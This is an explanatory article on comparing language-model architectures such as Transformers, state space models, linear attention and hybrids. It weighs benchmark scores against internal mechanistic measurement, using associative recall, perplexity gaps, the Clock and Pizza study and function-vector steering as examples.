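# Comparing neural network architectures by mechanism as well as by benchmark score

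## Architectures, the recall task and what a score measures

The architecture of a neural network is the fixed plan of which operations it performs and in what order. Training sets the weights, the many numbers those operations use. Two networks with the same architecture can behave quite differently because they learned from different data. Different architectures can also produce nearly the same text.

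The Transformer dominates language modelling, and the main complaint against it is the amount of computation it needs. *IBM Granite 4.0*, Soule and Bergmann's announcement of a family of models from IBM, gives the usual estimate that a Transformer's calculations quadruple when the text doubles in length. Researchers have proposed many designs that need less computation, and they mostly judge them by scores, such as how often a model answers correctly or how well it predicts text. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Aryaman Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scores give little information about why one architecture succeeds where another fails, and that researchers should also measure what happens inside the model. Judging that proposal requires knowing the components of an architecture, one small test task, and what the usual scores compute.

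### How information moves between tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. *Zoology* (Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) describes the outline that most such models share. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the last layer's vectors into probabilities. Each layer has a sequence mixer, which moves information between token positions, and a state mixer, which then works on each position separately. The state mixer is usually a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Architectures differ mostly in the sequence mixer, so a fair comparison changes only that part.

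The Transformer's mixer is softmax attention. From each token's vector it computes three more: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position i, it compares that position's query with the key of every position up to i, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and sums the values with those weights:

output at i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of the vectors, and both sums run over positions 1 to i. The weights depend on content, so a token can draw on any earlier token. But the model has to keep the key and value of every earlier token in memory, and this cache grows with the length of the text. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) attributes both the effectiveness and the inefficiency of attention to the fact that it does not compress its context at all.

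A state space model (SSM) compresses everything. It keeps a state h of fixed size and updates it at each token x:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, and the output is yₜ = C hₜ

The model uses the same amount of memory after a hundred tokens as after a million, but everything it needs later from the text has to fit in h. In the early SSMs, the matrices A, B and C stay the same at every step, so the same update applies to a crucial name and a filler word like "um". Gu and Dao addressed this with selection, which makes B, C and the size of the update step depend on the current token. One token can then leave the state nearly unchanged, while another resets it.

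Linear attention also has a fixed-size state, which it gets by replacing the exponential exp(q·k) in standard attention with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is some simple function of a vector. Since φ(q) factors out of the sum over earlier tokens, the model doesn't have to revisit those tokens. It keeps a running total S, adds φ(kᵢ)vᵢᵀ to it at each token, and reads the total out with φ(qᵢ), up to a normalising factor. The family names are used loosely. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) uses "linear attention" for SSMs too, because both kinds of model store information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state.

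A convolution also takes a weighted sum over earlier positions, but the weights depend only on how far back each token is, not on what the token is. A long convolution spans the whole text. An SSM with constant matrices is equivalent to a long convolution, since unrolling its recurrence gives the weights CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. A short convolution spans three or four tokens. It cannot search for anything, but it can add information about the preceding tokens to each token with little computation. Many designs also add gates, which multiply two signals number by number so that one can pass or block the other.

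### The models that recur

These components combine into a handful of architectures that researchers keep comparing.

| Architecture | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| Transformer | Softmax attention and an MLP in every layer |
| Mamba | An SSM with selection, a short convolution ahead of it, and no separate MLP |
| DeltaNet | Linear attention that partly or wholly overwrites what its state already holds for a key, where plain linear attention only adds |
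| Based | Linear attention across the whole text, plus a precise component for nearby tokens |
| H3 | Two SSMs in a row, one for the last few tokens and one for the whole text, with gates |
| Hyena | H3's plan, with a long convolution in place of the main SSM |
| BaseConv | One convolution, multiplied by a linear projection of the input |
| Hybrids | A few softmax attention layers among many SSM or linear-attention layers |

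Fu, Dao and colleagues introduced H3 in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) credits H3 with closing most of the language-modelling gap between SSMs and attention before selection was introduced. Simran Arora and colleagues designed BaseConv to prove results about gated convolutions in general, and showed that it can simulate any of them with only a modest increase in parameters and layers.

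The name Based refers to two different architectures, and a finding about one may not apply to the other. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024), the precise component is mainly softmax attention restricted to a sliding window of about 64 tokens. The version that Aryaman Arora and colleagues tested alternates layers of short convolution with layers of linear attention.

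Hybrids are the architectures on this list that companies now ship at scale. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, describes its Qwen3.5-9B of February 2026 as 32 layers in eight groups, each with three layers of Gated DeltaNet (DeltaNet with a gate that lets old content fade) and one of attention. The hybrid versions of Granite 4.0 that Zeng and colleagues study have 40 layers, four of softmax attention and 36 of Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) presents the Mamba-2 update as multiplying the old state by a decay factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, then adding the new material. Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear follow the same general design.

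### Associative recall

The test task that runs through this literature fits on one line:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The model has to predict the next token. The letters are keys, the digits are values, and the last C is the query, so the right answer is 3, the value that followed C earlier. (These keys are tokens in the text and are only loosely related to the key vectors inside attention.) The pairs change at random between examples, so memorising them in training doesn't help, and the model has to get the answer from the context.

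Predicting ordinary text constantly requires the same kind of recall. A novel introduces a surname once and later uses it without explanation, and a program defines a variable and uses it forty lines later. Simran Arora and colleagues tried to count such cases in the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. They looked for two-token sequences that had already occurred in the same passage and were rare in the training data, and counted the second token of each as a case of recall. These tokens made up 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the average gap in prediction quality between attention and the gated convolutions of the day. This result is the best reason to take a toy task seriously. The count is rough because it includes only exact repeats, while real recall often involves paraphrase or intervening words.

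The task also comes in easier and harder versions. Fu and colleagues used a vocabulary of ten tokens and a single query. Gated convolutions could solve a test of this kind perfectly at most lengths but still trailed on real text. This led Simran Arora and colleagues to a multi-query version, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and many queries per sequence. Zeng and colleagues, who work with full-size chat models, write the task in words. They give the model a dictionary with entries such as "mango=wood", then ask for the value of mango.

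### Two ways to find the 3

Suppose a model has reached the final C and searches for a match. The obvious match is the earlier C, in third place, but the vector there encodes C, and the answer is in the next position. The model must have some way to connect the two positions.

Induction does this in advance. First, every position receives the identity of the token before it, so the vector at the 3 encodes "3, after C". Then, at the final C, the model looks for a position marked "after C", finds the 3 and copies it. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described how Transformers do this with attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. One head in an early layer copies the previous token forward, and a head in a later layer, the induction head, does the lookup. Olsson and colleagues argued that this circuit accounts for much of what Transformers learn from the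 examples in a prompt.

Direct retrieval is the label that Aryaman Arora and colleagues give to a solution in which one layer appears to deliver the answer straight to the query, with no earlier token holding the key for later use. An SSM layer could manage this by building up the list of pairs in its own running state. Token by token, the two solutions look like this:

| Token | Induction: the token's vector after step one | Direct retrieval: the layer's running state |
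|---|---|---|
| A | A | no pair yet |
| 2 | 2, after A | A→2 |
| C | C, after 2 | A→2 |
| 3 | 3, after C | A→2, C→3 |
| F | F, after 3 | A→2, C→3 |
| 9 | 9, after F | A→2, C→3, F→9 |
| D | D, after 9 | A→2, C→3, F→9 |
| 1 | 1, after D | A→2, C→3, F→9, D→1 |
| C | step two finds "after C" and copies 3 | the layer reads out the entry for C, which is 3 |

Fu and colleagues worked out how a single H3 layer could do the second of these. For the pair C 3, the first SSM delays its input by one token, so it outputs C when the 3 arrives. A gate that opens for C lets the 3 through to the second SSM, which stores it and outputs it at every position from then on. A last gate blocks that output unless the current token is C. A full layer runs many such channels in parallel, enough to cover the other pairs.

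From outside, this layer takes in a query and outputs an answer. Inside it, the delay associates C with 3 before any lookup happens, much as the first step of induction does. The distinction between the two solutions therefore depends partly on how closely one examines the layer, and "direct retrieval" is best read as a description of what can be observed between layers, which leaves open what happens within a layer.

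The distinction matters in practice because the two can reach capacity at different points. A Transformer that uses induction has a marked vector in its cache for every pair, however many there are, whereas a fixed-size state has to hold all the pairs at once. Simran Arora and colleagues proved in their 2024 paper that any recurrent model that solves the multi-query task exactly needs a state that grows at least in proportion to the length of the input.

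### What the scores compute

Accuracy, likelihood and perplexity are all behavioural metrics, meaning that one can compute them from a model's outputs without opening it up.

Accuracy is the share of test questions on which the right answer gets the highest probability. Likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the right answer, usually averaged over questions. Suppose the right answer is 3. One model gives it a probability of 0.4 and splits the rest evenly between 2, 9 and 1, while a second model gives it 0.99. Both models are counted as correct, so only likelihood distinguishes them. Accuracy can also miss partial success. A model that gives 0.45 to 3 and 0.5 to 2 scores zero on that question, although it has nearly ruled out every other answer.

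Perplexity extends likelihood to running text, where the model predicts every token from the ones before it. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss over the text. A perplexity of 11 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In *Zoology*, a Transformer with 125 million parameters had an average loss of 2.40 on the Pile, which gives a perplexity of 11.01.

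An average over all tokens can hide a large gap on a few of them. A somewhat larger Hyena model in the same experiment averaged 2.45, close to the Transformer's score. On the recall tokens alone it averaged 1.61 against the Transformer's 0.77, and on all other tokens the two were level. Because recall tokens are 6.4% of the text, the gap of 0.84 on them adds only about 0.05 to the overall average.

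Ties can mislead in the same way. Simran Arora and colleagues (2024) compared Based and Mamba models of roughly 360 million parameters, trained on identical data, and measured a perplexity of 8.65 for Based and 8.64 for Mamba. On FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents, Based scored 11.7% and Mamba 6.5%. On SWDE, which does the same with web pages, Mamba scored 25.6% and Based 22.8%. Each model did better on one of the two extraction tests, and the scores don't show why.

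A difference in score between finished products is harder still to interpret. IBM reports that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 model, released in April 2026 (*Granite-4.1-8B*, 2026), consistently matches or beats a 32-billion-parameter Granite 4.0 model. The newer model has the simpler architecture, but IBM credits the gain to better data and staged training. Soule and Bergmann had given much the same explanation for Granite 4.0, whose small conventional Transformer also beat a larger predecessor. When the data, training and architecture all change together, the difference in score cannot be attributed to the architecture.

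Researchers can fix that part of the problem by training every architecture on the same data at the same size, as the better studies do. A difference in scores then shows that one architecture did worse than another under that training. It doesn't show whether the weaker architecture rules out a good solution or training failed to find one. When two models tie, they may still solve the task in different ways, so their scores might differ on a longer text or after an engineer removes a component. Advocates of scores and advocates of internal measurement disagree about what a difference or a tie implies about an architecture.

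## The case for comparing architectures by performance alone

People who use a language model care about its outputs. If two models answer equally well at equal cost, differences in their internals don't matter to those users. A score, such as the probability of the right answer, also has the same definition for every architecture. An internal measurement has to pick out a component, and Mamba has no separate MLP to compare with a Transformer's. Scores are also easy to compute, since this only requires running the model.

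A defender of scores can argue that detailed scores show why a model did well or badly, and that the usual complaint that they don't applies only to coarse ones. To find out why a model fails, a researcher can write a test that needs a single skill, make it harder in one respect at a time, and see when accuracy falls. Several of the most useful findings about architectures came from this method, without anyone measuring activations.

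### From a perplexity gap to the design of Based

One such investigation began with the count of recall tokens in *Zoology*. Simran Arora and colleagues trained 17 models of five architectures. At around 160 million parameters, recall tokens accounted for 88% of the gap between H3 and attention. They accounted for all of the gap between attention and Hyena, and between attention and RWKV, a recurrent design that the researchers treat as a gated convolution. Making the models bigger helped little. A Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 3.43 on recall tokens, while an attention model a twentieth of its size, trained on a fifth as much text, had 2.41.

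Simran Arora and colleagues next varied the width of small two-layer models (the length of each token's vector) on multi-query recall. Attention solved the task with a width of 64 at every sequence length tested, up to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions stayed below 90% accuracy unless their width at least matched the sequence length. The researchers explain that the distance between a query and its matching key changes from text to text, so a convolution, whose weights are fixed, must be set up in advance to handle every possible distance.

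They then tested the diagnosis on ordinary text by adding attention to three layers of a BaseConv model. They applied it only to selected tokens, chosen either at random or because the same token had occurred earlier in the passage.

| Model, about 360 million parameters | Perplexity on recall tokens | Perplexity on all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BaseConv | 5.98 | 11.01 |
| BaseConv with attention on random tokens | 6.17 | 12.94 |
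| BaseConv with attention on repeated tokens | 2.35 | 9.54 |
| Transformer | 1.98 | 9.44 |

The two modified models use the same amount of computation, so the difference between them comes from where the attention acts. This is strong evidence that missing recall caused most of the gap. At the smaller of the two sizes tested, random placement also helped, but much less. The experiment doesn't show how the added layers find the answer.

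In a 2024 paper, Simran Arora and colleagues studied how a model's recall depends on the size of its memory, or state. Within each architecture, a larger state almost always improved recall. Architectures with equal state sizes still differed, with Mamba making the best use of a small state and H3 and Hyena performing much worse. The researchers designed Based to combine linear attention with sliding windows because the two have opposite weaknesses. A sliding window excludes distant tokens, while linear attention, they hypothesised, lacks the precision to compare neighbouring ones.

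At 1.3 billion parameters, Based had a perplexity of 7.43, against 7.48 for Mamba and 7.26 for a Transformer. On the FDA extraction test, Based scored 24%, Mamba 13% and the Transformer 73%. Based also generated text about 24 times as fast as the Transformer. Reasoning from test scores had therefore produced an efficient model that was better than Mamba, though still far behind the Transformer at recall.

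The explanation for why Based works is less certain. Simran Arora and colleagues write that they "suspect" the sliding windows handle the precise local shifts that recall needs. When they retrained a 360-million-parameter Based model without the windows, its FDA score fell only from 11.7% to 10.2%. When they removed its short convolutions instead, the score fell to 2.4%. The convolutions may have been handling the local shifts, or these differences may be mostly noise. In *Physics of Language Models, Part 4.1*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that the FDA scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models can move by nine points when only the random seed changes.

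### What a fixed state can hold

Sometimes arithmetic is enough to explain why a model fails a task. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) studied copying, in which a model reads a string and then repeats it. A fixed-state model has to repeat the string from its state alone, and the same state always produces the same output. If the state has only four possible settings, the model can produce at most four different outputs. There are 16 two-letter strings over a four-letter alphabet, so the model must get at least 12 of them wrong.

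In general, a state of b bits has 2ᵇ settings, and there are Dᴸ strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of size D. If all strings are equally likely, then

share of strings copied correctly ≤ 2ᵇ / Dᴸ

To copy reliably, the state therefore needs about L·log₂D bits. A random letter carries log₂26, or about 4.7 bits, so a string of 300 letters carries about 1,410. A model with a 1,000-bit state could copy at most one such string in 2⁴¹⁰. This limit doesn't apply to a Transformer, because its cache grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer Transformer can copy using a lookup much like induction, except that it matches the last few tokens instead of just one. The width it needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

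The bound holds for every fixed-state model, regardless of how it is trained or how it works internally, and no experiment on activations could make it more certain. But it applies only when the text is too large for the state, and real states are large. Jelassi and colleagues give the example of a state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each, or 32,000 bits in total. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the state can hold roughly 2,000 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues add that a model with a large enough state may still not learn to use it.

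Their own experiment seems to be a case of this. They trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters, and the Transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model. Yet 45 numbers of 32 bits could hold any of those strings, so limited capacity can hardly explain the difference. Allen-Zhu made a similar count for one of his tasks, where the input contained at most 1,700 bits and the Mamba-2 model that struggled with it had a state of about 1.2 million numbers. He concluded that such models make errors in compressing and retrieving information, and that these errors accumulate over several steps. The count rules out a shortage of space but doesn't distinguish between the remaining explanations, one of which is that training failed to find a solution the architecture allows.

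### Small tests that predict large results

A test can also be useful without explaining anything. Training a large model for every candidate design takes a lot of compute, so designers want a quick test that predicts how each would turn out. Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) built six tasks for this purpose in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* and called the method MAD (mechanistic architecture design). Despite the name, a MAD score is accuracy computed from outputs. Three tasks test recall: a plain version, one with keys and values several tokens long, and one with irrelevant tokens mixed in. The other three require a model to copy selected tokens in order, compress a sequence into a single vector, and memorise fixed facts.

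Poli and colleagues ran 21 architectures through the tasks, using two-block models that train in minutes. They gave all the fixed-state models the same total state size, so that none would score higher just because it had a larger memory. They then trained more than 500 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Successive versions of Hyena that scored higher on MAD also reached lower perplexity for the same training compute. Hybrids did best on the small tasks, and the best hybrids at larger scale used attention in about a quarter of their layers.

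Poli and colleagues report more noise when they compare different families of architecture than when they compare versions of one, so the prediction is weaker for choosing between families, where a designer might need it most. Scores on the memorisation task barely varied and predicted nothing. The ranking of architectures also changed with the form of the data. On text split into single bytes, Transformers had higher perplexity than every alternative tested, including those with no attention.

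*A Predictive Mechanistic Benchmark for Language Modeling in Transformers and State-Space Models* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, takes the same approach further. Its 28 synthetic tasks test retrieval, aggregation and combinations of skills, and the full set runs in under an hour on one graphics processor. The resulting rankings correlate with language-modelling loss. The thesis also proposes a new architecture, Hydra, and presents the benchmark as a way to develop such designs quickly. Hydra puts attention, Mamba and another SSM component, STU, side by side within each layer, whereas most hybrids alternate whole layers. At 150 million and 1 billion parameters, it matched or beat both Transformers and alternating hybrids, and its lead grew with model size.

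Both projects check their small tests against perplexity or loss, which is reasonable if the aim is to lower loss. But a benchmark could predict average loss perfectly and still miss a large gap in recall. The correlation would also be the same however the models solved the tasks.

### Canon layers and the noise in ordinary benchmarks

Allen-Zhu makes the most developed argument for replacing ordinary benchmarks with synthetic tasks. Academic groups often compare architectures using models with about 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of text. He trained models of this size with different random seeds and found that their scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by up to 8 on the SWDE extraction test, so a published gain of two points can easily be due to chance. Harder skills don't appear at this scale. He gave models three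 people's birth years, followed by three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked for Bob's year. Every model did about as well as guessing, so the test couldn't rank them.

His alternative is to train models of under 100 million parameters on unlimited synthetic data that exercises one skill. He uses five tasks:

- Depo: follow a chain of links for a given number of steps.
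- Brevo: list everything that an item depends on.
- Capo: store facts about invented people in the weights.
- Mano: do arithmetic with memorised tables.
- Lano: write sentences that obey an artificial grammar.

On tasks like these, one architecture may score 90% and another 5%.

The tasks led him to Canon layers, which are short convolutions placed at several points in a network. At position t, a Canon layer adds to the vector h a weighted sum of itself and its three predecessors:

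h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

The weights w are learned, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. With Canon layers, Transformers could follow chains two to four times as long. Allen-Zhu also removed the short convolution that Mamba-2 already contains, and Mamba-2's performance dropped to the level of gated linear attention, a much simpler design. He concluded that the convolution contributes more to Mamba-2 than the SSM does.

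*Physics of Language Models, Part 4.2* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested these findings at a larger scale on real text, training 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens each. Canon layers improved the Transformer in every matched comparison. With Canon layers, gated linear attention nearly matched Gated DeltaNet's average score on 13 standard benchmarks, as expected from the small tasks. A small run takes 10 to 128 GPU-hours, and a large one takes 7,000 to 40,000.

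The large models also had a weakness that the standard benchmarks missed. Allen-Zhu stated five people's birth years, spread 2,000 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the statements, and asked for the first person's year. Two of the 8-billion-parameter models compare as follows:

| Model, both with Canon layers | Average of 13 benchmarks | Birth years retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 67.9 | 68.2% |
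| Transformer | 67.1 | 98.2% |

Perplexity did not predict retrieval reliability either. At this size, every linear model had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the plain Transformer but retrieved birth years less reliably with just 500 tokens of background.

This is a good answer to the complaint that scores hide things, because a simple question revealed what 13 benchmarks had missed. But someone had to think of that question, and all these models scored at least 99.4% at 500 tokens on a popular retrieval test, which involves finding one odd sentence about a "magic number" in a long text. Researchers who rely on synthetic tasks also disagree about which ones matter. Allen-Zhu rejects associative recall and copying as too shallow to test an architecture, and generalisation to longer inputs as too unstable. But Simran Arora and colleagues based their case on recall, and Jelassi and colleagues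 based theirs on copying, partly at lengths beyond those in training.

Allen-Zhu's explanation of the tie between gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet is also an inference. Their training losses are nearly equal when both have Canon layers, so he suggests that Gated DeltaNet's more elaborate update mostly supplies the short-range mixing that Canon layers provide directly. That fits the scores, but the update might also do something that doesn't raise them. At 3 billion parameters, both models averaged 64.2 on the benchmarks, but with 2,000 tokens of background, gated linear attention retrieved 71.4% of the birth years and Gated DeltaNet 54.9%. He found no consistent winner across sizes, so this gap may be chance. He doesn't dismiss internal evidence. He had probed some models on Depo but left the results out of Part 4.1 to keep it focused on comparing architectures.

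### Hybrids and the limits of task design

Part 4.1 also leaves out hybrids, on the grounds that a combined score blurs what each component contributes. *Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) compared hybrids with Transformers and SSMs, all at 150 to 160 million parameters. In its first task, a model reads a sequence, sees two tokens from it again, and must output the three tokens that originally came next. The hybrids needed the fewest examples to learn this, about a tenth as many as pure SSMs. After training on sequences of up to 100 tokens, they remained almost perfect on much longer ones, and their accuracy slipped only at around ten times the training length. Transformers with standard position encoding did poorly on longer sequences.

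Putting the two query tokens first helped every architecture handle longer sequences, and Mamba-2 improved the most. With the query first, a model can discard everything that doesn't match as it reads. Since this mainly reduces how much the model has to store, the result suggests that limited memory is one cause of the SSMs' difficulty.

In the second task, a model receives one token from the sequence and must output its position. Transformers did best, and the hybrids did worse even though they also contain attention. Pantazopoulos and colleagues could not explain this from the scores, so they looked at the vectors that the models had learned for the position labels. Labels for adjacent positions had similar vectors in models with SSM components but not in Transformers.

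In their first abstract, from March 2026, Pantazopoulos and colleagues wrote that this property "explains both the strengths and limitations" of SSMs and hybrids. The revised abstract drops that claim and describes a difference in how the architectures learn positions. The revised version is safer, because a pattern in a model's vectors might not affect its answers. To find out, a researcher would have to change the vectors and see whether the answers change. Their suggestion that attention helps a hybrid by correcting the SSM's state would need a similar test, because they inferred it from the hybrids' higher scores.

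## The case for measuring mechanisms as well

Advocates of internal measurement want to keep benchmark scores too. Aryaman Arora and colleagues report accuracy and likelihood for the models whose internals they examine, but they object to how researchers use synthetic tasks such as associative recall. Such tasks each isolate one skill, and induction is known to be a good way to perform associative recall. Researchers could check whether a model has learned induction, but they have mostly checked only its answers, which Arora and colleagues call a missed opportunity.

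They don't set out the underlying argument step by step, but it runs roughly like this:

1. A score summarises a model's outputs on a finite set of test inputs.
2. Many different procedures produce the same outputs on that set.
3. Some of those procedures produce different outputs on other inputs.
4. So a score does not identify the procedure a model uses.
5. Explaining why a model succeeds or fails requires knowing something about its procedure.
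6. So a score alone does not explain success or failure.

A model's score on a finite test can fit more than one hypothesis about how the model works, a problem philosophers of science call underdetermination. For example, a list of the test questions with the model's answers would match its score exactly but be useless for anything else.

An explanation may not always need to identify the model's procedure. The counting argument of Jelassi and colleagues explains some copying failures regardless of the procedure. The case for studying mechanisms therefore applies to results that the architecture doesn't already force, such as copying errors in a model whose state is more than large enough to store the input.

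A researcher can also add more tests. Each one rules out some procedures the network might be using, and researchers need to rule out only the plausible ones. How much internal measurement adds depends partly on whether researchers can think of the right tests without it, and partly on whether knowing a mechanism helps to predict performance on new inputs.

Psychologists faced the same problem earlier when studying people. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished what a system computes from the representation and algorithm it uses, and both from the physical hardware. Zenon Pylyshyn drew a related distinction for computer models of thought. A program that only gives the same outputs as a person is weakly equivalent to that person. Strong equivalence requires a match at the level of the program, though the hardware may differ, as a University of Southampton course discussion of Pylyshyn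 explains. Psychologists had to rely on indirect evidence such as response times and verbal reports. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that such evidence cannot decide between rival models unless the states in a model correspond to types of brain state, so the study of mental procedures has to go together with the study of the brain. Comparing procedures is easier in neural networks because researchers can read and change every activation, but they still have to decide how large a difference makes two procedures different.

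### Two procedures that tie at eight pairs

Take the recall task with digits as values, so that a blind guess is right one time in ten. One procedure keeps an entry for every pair. Another has a table with eight slots, and once the table is full, each new pair overwrites the oldest. The test asks about one pair, chosen at random. With n pairs, where n is more than eight, the table still holds the right entry with probability 8/n. Otherwise the procedure guesses:

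accuracy = 8/n + (1 − 8/n) × 1/10

| Number of pairs | An entry for every pair | Eight slots |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 55% |
| 32 | 100% | 32.5% |
| 64 | 100% | 21.3% |

Numbers like these are easy to misread in three ways. The simplest mistake is to assume that two procedures with the same score work the same way. Someone who stops testing at eight pairs sees equal scores, and may choose the procedure that uses less memory and then run it on long documents.

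People can also blame a low score on the wrong cause. Suppose a model scores 55% with 16 pairs. It may have only eight slots, or it may store all 16 pairs but fail to find the right one half the time. In both cases it guesses on the half it can't answer, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%. A bigger memory would help only the eight-slot model.

Scoring each position separately would distinguish these two models. The eight-slot model gets the last eight pairs right every time and the earlier ones right 10% of the time, while the model with the faulty lookup scores 55% at every position. But a third model that stored a random half of its entries wrongly and looked them all up perfectly would also score 55% at every position. A researcher could design another test for this case, or check directly whether the right information reaches the place where the model stores it.

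The remaining mistake is to credit a component that the model doesn't use. A hybrid model might contain both procedures. With eight pairs or fewer it would score 100%, but so would either procedure alone, so the score doesn't show which one supplied the answers. A designer who had just added the table would be tempted to credit it. In practice, some Transformers that engineers converted into hybrids turned out to make almost no use of their new linear attention.

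### The Clock and the Pizza

A well-known example of a tie comes from arithmetic. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small Transformers to add numbers modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. They looked closely at two networks, one with ordinary attention and one with uniform attention, which gives every token the same fixed weight. Both networks reached perfect accuracy.

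Both networks place the 59 numbers around circles, so that the number a sits at an angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/59. In the procedure that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, the network adds the two angles and reads off the result, which requires multiplying signals from the two inputs. In the Pizza, it averages the two points instead. The average lies somewhere inside the circle, and the answer depends on which slice it falls in. The two procedures give a candidate answer c these output values:

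Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both are largest when c is the right answer. But the extra factor in the Pizza shrinks towards zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Networks make up for this by using several circles at once.

| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Uniform attention |
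|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Similarity of the output's response to small changes in each input | 33% | 99% |
| Independence of the right answer's output from the distance between a and b (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles left in | 100% | 91.4% |

Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with ordinary attention used the Clock and the other network used the Pizza. When they trained many networks with mixtures of the two kinds of attention, the algorithm shifted from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. One of their measurements requires only the networks' outputs. It measures how much the output for the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs. A finer behavioural metric was therefore enough to tell the two networks apart, though only for someone who already had the Pizza formula in mind.

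Later work disputes this conclusion. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, one of each kind. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and analysed each group as a whole. In both networks, the groups' signals formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle, as the Pizza does. They also compared hundreds of newly trained networks and found those with ordinary attention almost indistinguishable from those with uniform attention. They accept that the Clock is possible in theory but write that it "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both networks with one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder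 theorem, but notes that they differ at a lower level.

So the Clock and the Pizza are weaker evidence than they seemed in 2023 that networks with equal scores can use different algorithms. The two may be variants of one algorithm, depending on how finely one describes them. Accuracy was perfect in both networks, so it could not settle the question, and the internal measurements haven't settled it to everyone's satisfaction either.

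### Function vectors in language models

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2026) looked for similar ties in full language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They studied in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For example, a prompt might list several countries with their capitals and end with a country whose capital is missing.

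Earlier research on Transformers had traced this ability partly to a few attention heads whose output, called a function vector, seems to encode the task. To find such heads, Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then put this average into prompts with shuffled examples and measured how much more likely the right answer became. Next, they added the averages at the highest-ranked heads on prompts with no examples, a technique known as steering. If those heads carry the task, the model should then perform it better.

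The results below are F1 scores out of 100 on 17 datasets of facts and word transformations. This measure is related to accuracy and gives every possible answer equal weight.

| Model | Type | No examples | 16 examples | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Transformer | 24.8 | 68.0 | Improves |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Transformer | 36.1 | 69.6 | Improves |
| Mamba-1.4B | SSM | 13.9 | 62.4 | Improves |
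| Mamba-2-1.3B | SSM | 20.5 | 60.7 | Little change |
| Zamba2-1.2B | Hybrid | 25.0 | 62.6 | Improves, mainly through attention |
| Hymba-1.5B | Hybrid | 23.1 | 60.4 | Improves, mainly through attention |

With 16 examples, the four non-Transformer models score within about two points of one another. Yet steering works on Mamba and hardly at all on Mamba-2. When Wang and colleagues instead replaced the top heads' outputs with an uninformative average, Mamba-2's performance dropped about as much as the other models' did. Its heads evidently matter, but they don't seem to carry the task in a form that can be added to another prompt. Wang and colleagues speculate that Mamba-2 learns from examples by some other mechanism.

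The different results for Mamba and Mamba-2 may simply reflect how the experiment defines a head. Mamba's sequence mixer isn't divided into heads, so the experiment counts each layer as one head, while each Mamba-2 layer has many small heads. Steering the top tenth of heads therefore changes whole layers in Mamba but only scattered parts of layers in Mamba-2. Wang and colleagues suggest that a Mamba-2 head may be too small to hold a task. If so, the two models might store the task in similar ways, and the method would detect it only in Mamba. The models also had different training data, which Wang and colleagues could not control, and Qwen and Llama differ somewhat internally even though their attention layers are similar.

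Evidence from hybrid models helps show which components to credit for a score. Zamba2 has six attention layers among 37 Mamba-2 layers, and Hymba runs attention and Mamba side by side in every layer. In both, steering the attention heads raised scores far more than steering the SSM heads did, so the SSM alone probably doesn't explain the scores. But the SSM still matters, because when Wang and colleagues removed Hymba's heads one at a time, removing the Mamba head in the first layer always caused the largest loss on these datasets. Steering tests whether a component can get the model to do the task, while removal tests whether the model depends on that component, and a component can matter in one way but not the other.

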